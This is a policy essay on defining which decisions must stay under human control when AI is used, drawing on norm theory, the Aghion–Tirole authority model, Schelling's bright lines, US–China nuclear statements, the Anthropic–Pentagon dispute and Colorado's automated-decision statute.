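# Defining which decisions must stay under human authority, and how precisely

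## The norm and the two terms it leaves undefined

The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that humans, not machines, make or control consequential decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, who leaves prison on parole, and whether a weapon fires. Support for it is broad. The artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 900 others have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains the sentence "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."

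Few people object to this norm, but few could apply it, because it leaves both its scope and the required degree of human control undefined. It leaves open which decisions are consequential, meaning important enough for the norm to cover. It also leaves open what a human has to do for the decision to be their own, whether that is reading the file, understanding the machine's reasons, or merely signing. Legislators, diplomats and campaigners mostly agree that humans should keep authority, but they have filled these gaps in quite different ways and disagree about how precisely the norm should be written.

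### What makes something a norm

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" implies a shared judgement. People who break a norm meet disapproval, while people who keep a thoroughly settled one meet no reaction, because everyone takes it for granted. Researchers can't observe a shared judgement directly, so they look for the justifications it prompts. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treat the strength of a norm as separate from actual behaviour. By the same reasoning, if a company lets software dismiss its staff and then explains at length that a manager was really in charge,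 it has broken the human-authority norm, but its explanation is evidence that the norm exists.

The political scientist Jurkovich (2019) points out in *What Isn't a Norm?* that a law can be complete and valid even if hardly anyone has heard of it or believes in it, whereas a norm exists only while some community shares it. In her college dormitory, for example, streaming films without paying was illegal, but nobody thought less of anyone for doing it. She also gives the example of torture, which 63 percent of Americans called "often" or "sometimes" justified in a 2016 poll, although the United States has ratified the convention against it. So a statute on automated hiring does not prove that employers feel bound by anything beyond the statute, and employers may feel bound where no statute exists.

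Jurkovich's second distinction, between norms and moral principles, matters more for the human-authority norm. On her account, a norm joins a particular actor to a particular action with a sense of obligation, specifically enough that people can identify a violator. Without the actor, it is only a moral principle. A whole society may share the principle "Nobody should have to live on the streets" and do nothing beyond regretting that people do, because the principle leaves nobody to blame. She also classes "sustainable development" as a moral principle.

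Another line of the declaration, "Humanity must remain in control", looks like a principle by this test, because it doesn't specify who has failed, or at what, when a bank's software turns down a loan. By contrast, the declaration also demands that developers not design AI systems able to control weapons of mass destruction, and whoever builds one violates that demand. If Jurkovich is right, defining scope and control is part of what turns a widely shared sentiment into a norm. Hadden and Seybert, whom Jurkovich cites, instead treat the vagueness of "sustainable development" as a stage in the process of defining a norm, and human authority over AI could be seen the same way.

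### Who wants it, and why

Public support for human control is easy to document. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from the summer of 2026, reports a survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI system make the final decision on whom a firm hires, who gets a loan or a college place, who leaves prison on parole or whose medical procedure comes first. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI involved at all. The respondents came from an online panel with quotas, not a random sample, but the margin is too wide for that to matter much. In a poll by the declaration's organisers, 80 percent of 1,004 likely voters preferred humans in charge and 10 percent did not. That poll deserves less weight because the only alternative it offered was fast, lightly regulated AI.

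In the Rutgers figures, 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision. Their position therefore depends heavily on the difference between assisting and deciding.

People want this norm partly because they want a human to hear their case in matters that can change a life, and partly because they worry about institutions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms that replace human managers with AI decision-makers because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, even though none of them set out to surrender authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole economies, cultures and states, where human influence could erode step by step as institutions come to rely on AI. Both works offer arguments about the future, not measurements. But they explain why people who share the worry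 want a norm rather than a preference, which institutions would abandon as soon as it cost them money.

### Ten thousand applications and five recruiters

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a month. An AI system scores each one, and five recruiters sign the decisions. Under company policy, a human decides who is hired, and the signatures are evidence that this happens.

Each recruiter has 2,000 applications to review in a month of perhaps 160 working hours, which allows only 4.8 minutes per application even if the recruiter does no interviews or other work. A sensible recruiter might instead give 20 minutes to each of the 300 applicants with the highest scores. That would take 100 hours and leave about two minutes for each of the other 1,700, or less once interviews and meetings are included.

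Economists have a vocabulary for this situation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) who recommends a project. The principal learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and the agent is informed with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she is not, she does best to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, because overruling it blindly would risk something worse. The agent's favourite is worth only a fraction of *B* to her on average, a fraction the model labels α, for how far the two parties' interests agree. Her expected payoff is

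*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. The agent holds real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, so with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Aghion and Tirole were modelling human subordinates with careers and private interests, but their model also fits a scoring system reasonably well if α stands for how closely the scores track what the employer wants. The system always has a recommendation, so *e* is 1. The recruiters study 15 percent of the files properly, so *E* is 0.15, and the system has real authority over the other 85 percent. The recruiters aren't being lazy, because if α is 0.8, the employer still gets 83 percent of the value of perfect judgement, before counting the cost of anyone's time.

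The formula also implies that the better the scores are, the less the employer gains from checking them. Before costs, the gain from looking more closely, per unit of *E*, is (1 − *e*α)*B*, which comes to 0.2*B* at an α of 0.8 and 0.05*B* at 0.95. As the scores improve, more real authority therefore passes to the machine, while formal authority stays where it was. Aghion and Tirole also find that overload and urgency shift real authority downwards, and a recruiter with 2,000 files a month faces both. The model leaves out the applicant, because α measures how well the scores serve the employer, and a rejected candidate may have a different idea of a good decision.

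Real employers behave much like the imaginary one. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 of them. The main finding in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated even though a human clicked the button, while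 a successful candidate in the same round may have had a thorough human review.

The evidence shows that an employer can sincerely believe that humans make the decisions when, for most applicants, they do not. These employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so it is unclear from this evidence how common the practice is.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which addresses the same problem in research teams, treats human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial, and the human may be blamed for outcomes that no human could control. The paper adds that whoever chooses which options to present can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. A system that ranks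 10,000 people shapes the decision in this way.

### Four ways to fill the gaps

Lawyers have long argued over how much a drafter should settle in advance. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines a police officer who can ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour, and then the same officer told to "ensure safe driving". The speed limit is a rule and the instruction is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Kaplow treats simplicity as a separate matter, so a rule need not be simpler than a standard.

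The first of four main devices for defining human authority is the *bright line*, a prohibition that allows no exceptions or weighing of circumstances and whose breach is easy to recognise. The declaration's clause on weapons of mass destruction is an example. A bright line deals with scope by picking out a few decisions or designs, and with control by ruling the machine out. It would not help the 10,000 applicants unless it covered hiring.

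A *domain list* names the fields in which decisions count as consequential. The five decisions in the Rutgers survey could serve as the list, and with hiring on it, the list would cover all 10,000 applications. The drafter still has to choose a trigger, the degree of machine involvement at which the rule begins to apply. If the trigger is "solely automated", the employer will argue that the rule doesn't apply because the five recruiters are involved. Their involvement wouldn't exempt the employer if the rule covered any system that can "materially influence" a decision.

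A *process standard* specifies the human's part in the decision. It might require that the person have the evidence, the time and the power to overrule the machine. The ICO looks for a human who can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and who has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". In its view, the people who chose the scoring weights do not count, because they did so long before any particular candidate applied. A process standard can also be a fixed rule, such as "at least five minutes on every application". The employer with only 4.8 minutes for each would have to break that rule or hire a sixth recruiter.

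The drafter may instead use an *open term*, a phrase such as "meaningful human control" that the parties deliberately leave undefined so they can agree now and leave its meaning to regulators, courts or later practice. The declaration uses this phrase as a heading and explains it as the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems", which narrows its meaning only a little.

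In practice, drafters combine these devices. UK data protection law has a trigger, that a decision is "solely" automated, and defines it with an open term, that the decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO has then used a process standard to specify what that term means.

### Misfit and evasion

Any definition fixed in advance will fit some cases badly. Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning that people follow its terms even when doing so doesn't serve the reason behind them. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, uses age as a proxy for responsible driving. It is *over-inclusive* because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving, and *under-inclusive* because it lets careless adults drive. An official who set the age limit aside whenever it fitted badly would be treating it as a rule of thumb rather than a rule.

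A list with "hiring" on it would be both too broad and too narrow. It would cover software that rejects would-be lorry drivers who have no lorry licence, which hardly anyone objects to, but miss software that decides who sees the job advertisement, even though a person who never sees it has lost the job as surely as one with a red score. The second error may be harder to fix. Schauer observes that letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of power than extending the sign to bears and pigs, though he warns that this impression depends on which official errors one fears more. If that impression is sound, regulators will find it easier to exempt the licence check than to extend the rule to the advertisement.

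Misfit becomes a *definitional loophole* when an actor can comply with a norm's wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose a statute covers only rejections that are "solely automated," and an employer responds by having a recruiter click "confirm" on batches of 500. If the statute doesn't define "solely," the employer can argue that it has complied, even though nothing has changed for the applicants.

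*A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) disputes the usual view that loopholes come from imperfect drafting and that better drafting should reduce them. It starts from Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, and concludes that anyone who controls the agenda can manipulate any halfway decent voting rule. It then argues that legal rules are fundamentally like voting rules, and that most loopholes have nothing to do with over- or under-inclusion. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Sandroni and Katz, 2023) goes further and proves that every reasonable legal system is open to extensive manipulation by schemes that involve no lie and no breach of the law. It also finds that rules against evasion can have only limited success. A theorem about legal systems in general can't predict how easily people will get around a particular hiring statute, but it counts against the hope that one more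 round of definitions will close every loophole.

### Where the positions part

Advocates of bright lines and advocates of open terms could accept everything so far and still disagree about what to write down. Do specific norms hold better than vague ones, as advocates of bright lines tend to assume? How do people get round a definition once it is in force, and can drafters keep up with them? Can an outsider check that a recruiter's control is real, when a signature looks the same on the form whether or not the recruiter thought about the decision? Can humans lose authority through decisions that no definition covers, each too small to be called consequential?

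## The case for a few absolute prohibitions

The best argument for bright lines comes from Schelling (1980), an economist who studied how enemies limit a war when they can hardly talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he asked why the armies of the Second World War held back poison gas with almost no negotiation, and whether they could have kept to any other agreement about it.

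Schelling's answer starts from bargaining. Each side would rather accept some limit than have none, and many limits would do. Each side's decision about what to settle for depends on what it expects the other to accept, so the two could go on guessing about each other forever. In practice they stop at an option that stands out from its neighbours, which Schelling calls a focal point. Someone who has been demanding 60 percent of a sum can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if they fall back to 49, the other side will expect them to keep conceding. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river more credibly than at an arbitrary spot in a field.

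"No gas" stands out as a limit, as the river does, but "some gas" does not. An army might have proposed allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling grants that some of these limits might have made sense and that many might have been more impartial. But neither side could count on the other to pick the same one, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit. He illustrates this with a game in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicts that people who write something simple will match others, while those who specify bomb sizes or types of target will match few or none. The game is a thought experiment, so the prediction rests on the reader's intuition.

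A breach of a good line must also be unmistakable. Schelling wrote that such limits must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". This makes violations easier to spot, and he argues that it also discourages them. If one side crosses the only obvious line, both sides may fail to find another in time, and fear of that helps keep them behind the first. Using a bomb slightly heavier than an agreed weight would not cause the same fear.

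The argument applies to tacit bargains and weakens when the parties can negotiate. In *Arms and Influence*, a later book excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling observes that the countries fighting the Second World War kept to the Geneva conventions to a remarkable extent. Those conventions were detailed, even specifying how to mark a hospital roof, but diplomats had worked out the details in advance.

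Whether the human-authority norm needs bright lines therefore depends on who has to keep it. A parliament that regulates employers can make its rules as detailed as it likes. Rival nuclear powers have fewer chances to agree on such detail, which makes them closer to Schelling's enemies than to a parliament. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

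### Who decides to kill

Suppose two rival armies want to limit weapons that choose their own targets. If they let machines make some decisions to kill, they have to agree on how accurate the machines must be, how close to a village they may fire, and how many seconds a human should have to call off a strike. Ten seconds is no more natural a limit than nine. A rule that no machine may decide to kill a human being is simpler, just as a ban on all poison gas is simpler than a rule that allows some.

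Anyone who defends an absolute prohibition has to hold it against the most attractive exceptions. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls the neutron bomb, a small warhead meant to kill people with radiation while doing relatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents argued that its mildness would tempt commanders to use it where they would never use another nuclear weapon, and that this would weaken the barrier between nuclear and conventional war. The Carter administration did not go ahead with it. American arms controllers even dismissed, without argument, a scheme to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground.

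The equivalent exception here would be an autonomous weapon that kills fewer bystanders than soldiers do. An absolute ban would forbid that weapon too, and some people might die as a result. This is over-inclusion in Schauer's sense, and advocates of a bright line knowingly accept it. Schelling called the argument against the neutron bomb valid but took no position on whether it should have been decisive.

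The advocates face a harder problem in detecting breaches. People outside a government can detect a nuclear explosion, but they can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A ban on machine decisions can therefore meet Schelling's first requirement, that both sides pick out the same line, but fail his second, that any breach be obvious.

During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. According to Schelling, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria kept to this rule by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. The gesture was enough because the limit was meant to stop the war from spreading, and it did so whether or not the landings had any military meaning. An officer who presses a key to approve a strike that software has already chosen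 is making a similar gesture. But the human-authority norm is meant to ensure that someone judges the strike, and pressing the key does not achieve that.

### Does the "decision" include the warning?

The most prominent line of this kind dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding, but Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made it before.

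A ban on letting computers order a nuclear launch is a good line for governments to converge on, because a launch order is a single event and hardly anyone wants a computer to give it. Perry World House notes that governments have found launch by algorithm relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

The first problem is the word "decision". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) draws on his experience as a US lieutenant general to describe the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, decision-making, and directing the forces afterwards. Only one of the five is called decision-making. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications,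 and many other networks and sensors feed into them. If a country plans to launch on warning of an attack, its leader may have only minutes to decide.

Software might warn a president in that position that missiles are on the way and rank three possible responses, and the president might pick the first. This is consistent with the Lima statement because a human has made the decision. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president has formal authority and almost no chance to become informed, so most of the real authority lies with the software that produced the warning and the options.

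*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Soviet scare of this kind in 1983 as a warning. A partly automated early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American missile attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He was not deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so on a narrow reading of the Lima statement, a government could replace someone in his post with a program and still meet its commitment.

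The statement does not rule out the narrow reading. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, draws the same distinction between the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two presidents covered, and the integration of AI into the systems around it, which they did not.

Drafters have tried wider wording. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" clearly covers warning data, and probably the list of options too. Shanahan points out that the same language appeared in an early draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI but not in the final version. He doesn't say why, but the wider wording would require governments to agree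 on which actions are "critical", which is a matter of degree. Covering warning data serves the prohibition's purpose better but makes its boundary less clear.

States may be some way from agreeing on the details. Su and colleagues found broad support for human control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions it covers, and each country understands human control differently. They even differ on what nuclear command, control and communications includes. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the US definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning.

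Since Lima, the two governments have made new commitments without defining the line more precisely. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Earlier that month, experts from both countries had warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for this, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A hotline would be useful in such a crisis, but it doesn't settle who or what may make the decisions.

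In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached an agreement on military AI that went beyond nuclear weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the Lima sentence but works much less well as an absolute prohibition, because two armies could argue indefinitely over which operations are "major", and a human can be "involved" without controlling anything. In the same interview Bessent also said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which is a different scope. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained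 how the agreement will work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposes turning the broad political principle into operational safeguards, which would mean giving up some of the simplicity that made the principle easy to agree on.

### Lines that others have proposed

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, proposed two prohibitions to the states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention. The first prohibition would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the second would ban those that target people.

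The ban on targeting people comes closer to Schelling's idea of a line, because a designer knows whether a weapon is built to detect human beings or radar dishes, and the difference is one of kind. Hard cases remain, since a weapon that targets trucks will kill their drivers. The ban on unpredictable weapons is worded as a prohibition, but in Kaplow's terms it is a standard, because whoever judged a weapon afterwards would decide what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. Predictability comes in degrees, and each state would probably judge its own weapons predictable enough.

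A wider campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed in September 2025. Launched at the United Nations with more than 200 prominent signatories, it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Earlier that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley helped to organise the call, had set out criteria for a good red line with several co-authors. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a breach should be a severe and obviously unacceptable harm, and the line should apply in every country and context.

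Schelling would have recognised the demand for clarity. The demand for obvious unacceptability requires that people already find an act abhorrent before anyone commits it, which he mostly left to tradition. But some of the campaign's examples are less clear than its criteria require. Its suggested line on weapons forbids killing without "meaningful human control", so governments could all accept the line and still disagree about whether any of them had crossed it. Its nuclear example covers launch authority, which is clear, but also "critical" command decisions, which raises the same difficulty as the 2022 wording.

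### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute in 2026 tested two such prohibitions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier set further limits. When Anthropic would not drop its demand, the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

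Anthropic's two prohibitions were of different kinds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. A ban that lapses once models are reliable enough is a reliability threshold, and the parties would have to agree on when models had met it.

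OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The wording it published lets the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The strength of this limit depends on those rules, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning any class of weapon outright. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen it, and that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. Running only in the cloud may well restrict military use more than the clause does. The clause still depends on the Pentagon's own open term, "appropriate levels", whereas Anthropic had asked for a limit that did not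 depend on Pentagon policy.

The government had made two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of them unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases concern how the government treated a supplier, so neither is likely to settle when a machine may fire a weapon.

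Schelling argued that a limit has authority because both sides recognise it and each knows that the other does. The Pentagon never accepted Anthropic's lines, so they never had this kind of authority. Anthropic could withhold its own product, but the Pentagon could buy from another company.

### What happens to everything else

The main objection to bright lines is that they cover very few decisions and may imply that people are free to automate the rest. Courts sometimes read statutes this way, reasoning that a legislature that names one thing means to exclude others. Schelling's own account of the Korean War, in the passage Isegoria reproduces, supports the objection. Both sides kept to clear limits on territory and weapons, but within those limits the war was "all out". Likewise, a government that has promised to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch could feel freer to automate its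 warning system or conventional forces.

Shanahan welcomes the consensus on nuclear launch but thinks it overshadows the less understood danger that AI will shape what leaders believe is happening. He also saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, so the leaders in Lima may have given up something none of them wanted.

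Defenders of bright lines can answer that the lines were always meant to work alongside other rules. The Red Cross paired its two prohibitions with limits on every other autonomous weapon, covering the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the human's ability to step in and switch the weapon off. The absolute bans set a minimum, and those limits add to it. The bans also have to be few, because a single red line works by being obvious, and a list of forty would lose that advantage.

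Defenders of absolute prohibitions can also argue that the best time to draw a line is before anyone wants to cross it. In 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to break it down. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By 1964 President Johnson was citing 19 "peril-filled years" without nuclear use as a reason not to start. In Schelling's view, those years made any later use harder to justify. By the same reasoning, every year of human control over nuclear launch could add to a similar tradition.

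I would expect that tradition to build more slowly.

The world could see in each of those 19 years that nobody had used a nuclear weapon, but it mostly has to take governments' word that humans remain in control. Schelling also warned that an official who dislikes a barrier can dissolve it on occasions when it hardly matters, so that it is gone when it is needed. Each upgrade to the software that detects missiles or ranks a president's options could be such an occasion, because none would break the promise made in Lima.

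The defenders' reply works best for decisions that are rare, easy to distinguish and impossible to undo. It is of little use to the employer with 10,000 applications a month, because no single rejection stands out the way a launch order does.

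## The case for listing the decisions that count

A legislature can write "hiring" into a statute and so settle in advance that every hiring decision counts, even if no single rejection stands out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on May 14, 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, does this for seven fields, including jobs, loans and housing. When an automated tool has influenced a decision against someone in one of these fields, the organisation responsible must tell that person what part the tool played. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

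*New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, arguing that people who lose out on a home, a job or healthcare because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". Rodriguez did not have to explain what makes a decision count, because hardly anyone doubts that these decisions are important.

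The most practical advantage of a list is that people can know in advance which decisions the law covers. An employer can check whether hiring is on the list before buying a system to score applicants. If the statute instead covered "important decisions", the employer might not find out whether hiring counted until a court ruled, long after it had used the system to reject applicants.

A list also treats like cases alike. One rejected job applicant may have three other offers while another is about to lose their flat. Under a test of importance, an official would have to compare their circumstances, and might decide that warehouse jobs matter less than surgeons' jobs. If employment is on the list, both applicants have the same rights.

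A list also makes enforcement cheaper. Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, has to show that a decision concerned employment but not that it mattered. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. An office with that budget can't argue from scratch in every case about whether a decision is important enough to be covered.

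Kaplow's account of rules predicts these advantages, because a list sets the law's content before anyone acts. But they apply only to what the list covers, and a list of domains is never the whole definition.

### Domain, effect and trigger

Suppose a statute covers "employment" decisions without specifying which ones. An employer with 10,000 applications uses software to choose whom to interview and whether each interview takes place on Tuesday or Wednesday. Both decisions concern employment, but few people would want a right to appeal the day of their interview. The drafter therefore needs to say how much a decision must affect a person for the statute to cover it.

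The drafter also needs a trigger. A program that picks interviewees and one that corrects the spelling in a recruiter's notes may both contribute to the same rejection. The domain and effect are the same in either case, so only the trigger can distinguish the two programs.

The legislators' case for lists is strongest for a decision's domain, because a decision usually either concerns hiring or doesn't. The case gets weaker as a rule depends more on the effect (how much the decision affects someone) and the trigger (how much a machine influenced it), because both are matters of degree.

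### Seven domains

Colorado's seven domains are education, employment, residential property, financial and lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Some are narrower than they look. "Employment" means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a freelance driver who applies to a delivery platform may fall outside it. "Residential property" means buying or leasing a home in Colorado.

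The act sets a low threshold for how much a decision must affect someone. A decision is consequential if it "relates to" the provision of something in a covered domain, or to a person's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it. Only prices and other terms need a minimum effect. They count if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to a material degree. A slightly more expensive loan would probably not count, but one so expensive that the applicant has to give up on it would.

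Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, whereas California's rules cover only larger businesses and data traders. But the legislature made exceptions for whole industries. Insurers subject to an older Colorado statute on algorithms count as complying when they practise insurance. Most of the act does not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment. Insurance and healthcare are on the list, but many of the decisions people would expect the act to cover are subject to other or lighter rules.

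### Nine exclusions, four of them circular

The act then lists nine things that a consequential decision does not include. Five of them are exclusions by subject:

- advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation
- spreadsheets that need manual analysis and use no machine learning
- cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability and controls on money laundering
- compliance with economic sanctions
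- fraud prevention, including identity verification

The other four apply only where the activity or its output does not "materially influence" the decisions the act is meant to protect. They exclude low-stakes or routine decisions, summaries for human review, narrow procedural tasks, and routine academic administration.

This condition makes the definition circular. Suppose a school uses software to place pupils in tutoring groups. The act regulates the software if it materially influences a consequential decision. Placement relates to an educational opportunity, so it looks like a consequential decision, but the definition excludes routine student-support processes that do not materially influence a consequential decision. To know whether that exclusion applies, the school must already know whether placement is a consequential decision.

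A court could resolve the circularity by reading the last phrase as a reference to some later decision, such as admission to an advanced course. Tutoring groups would then fall outside the act unless they affected who got in. This reading is sensible and probably what the drafters meant. But the exclusion would then depend heavily on "routine" and "low-stakes", which the act does not define. Applying "low-stakes" also requires the judgement of importance that a list was supposed to make unnecessary.

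The AI Policy Working Group, which the governor had convened, drafted its *Proposed Bill* (2026) in March, two months before the governor signed the act. The draft excluded routine decisions that did not "materially affect" someone's eligibility or selection. The legislature replaced that phrase with "materially influence", which the act defines by reference to consequential decisions. This made the act's vocabulary more consistent but its definition more circular. It also widened the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks. In the draft, such a task lost its exemption if it contributed to a consequential decision at all, whereas under the act it loses the exemption only if it materially influences the decision.

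### How much influence is material

Because so little effect is required, the trigger largely determines which uses are covered. A tool's output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (one that is not too small to matter) and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

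The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify this by rule, and in August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two definitions of "de minimis" in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Being outweighed by other factors does not make it de minimis. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may not be substantial if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

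The two standards give very different results for the five recruiters, who between them read 1,500 applications properly and skim the rest. Standard 1 would probably bring all 10,000 decisions under the act, because the scores determine which applications get a proper reading, and that is more than a trivial role. Under Standard 2, the employer has a fair argument that the recruiters' own reading outweighed the score for the 1,500, but not for most of the others.

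Standard 2 covers fewer people, but it may serve the human-authority norm better, since it releases the employer from the act's duties only where a human did the work. An employer under Standard 1 has less reason to pay for careful reading, because its legal duties are the same either way. The drawback of Standard 2 is that the employer can't tell from the software alone whether the act applies, and the answer may differ from one applicant to the next.

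Under both versions, a score or ranking was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the outcome was consistent with it and the decision-maker had either reviewed it or used it to screen what they saw. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the department's choice of Standard 2 in an October draft but criticized this presumption. Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who agrees with the software for independent reasons would trigger it, so employers would have to rebut it more often as the software became more accurate.

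Crenshaw is right that when a recruiter agrees with a score, an observer can't tell whether the recruiter thought hard or didn't think at all. But that is why somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and only the employer can record how its recruiters decide, while a rejected applicant has no way to find out.

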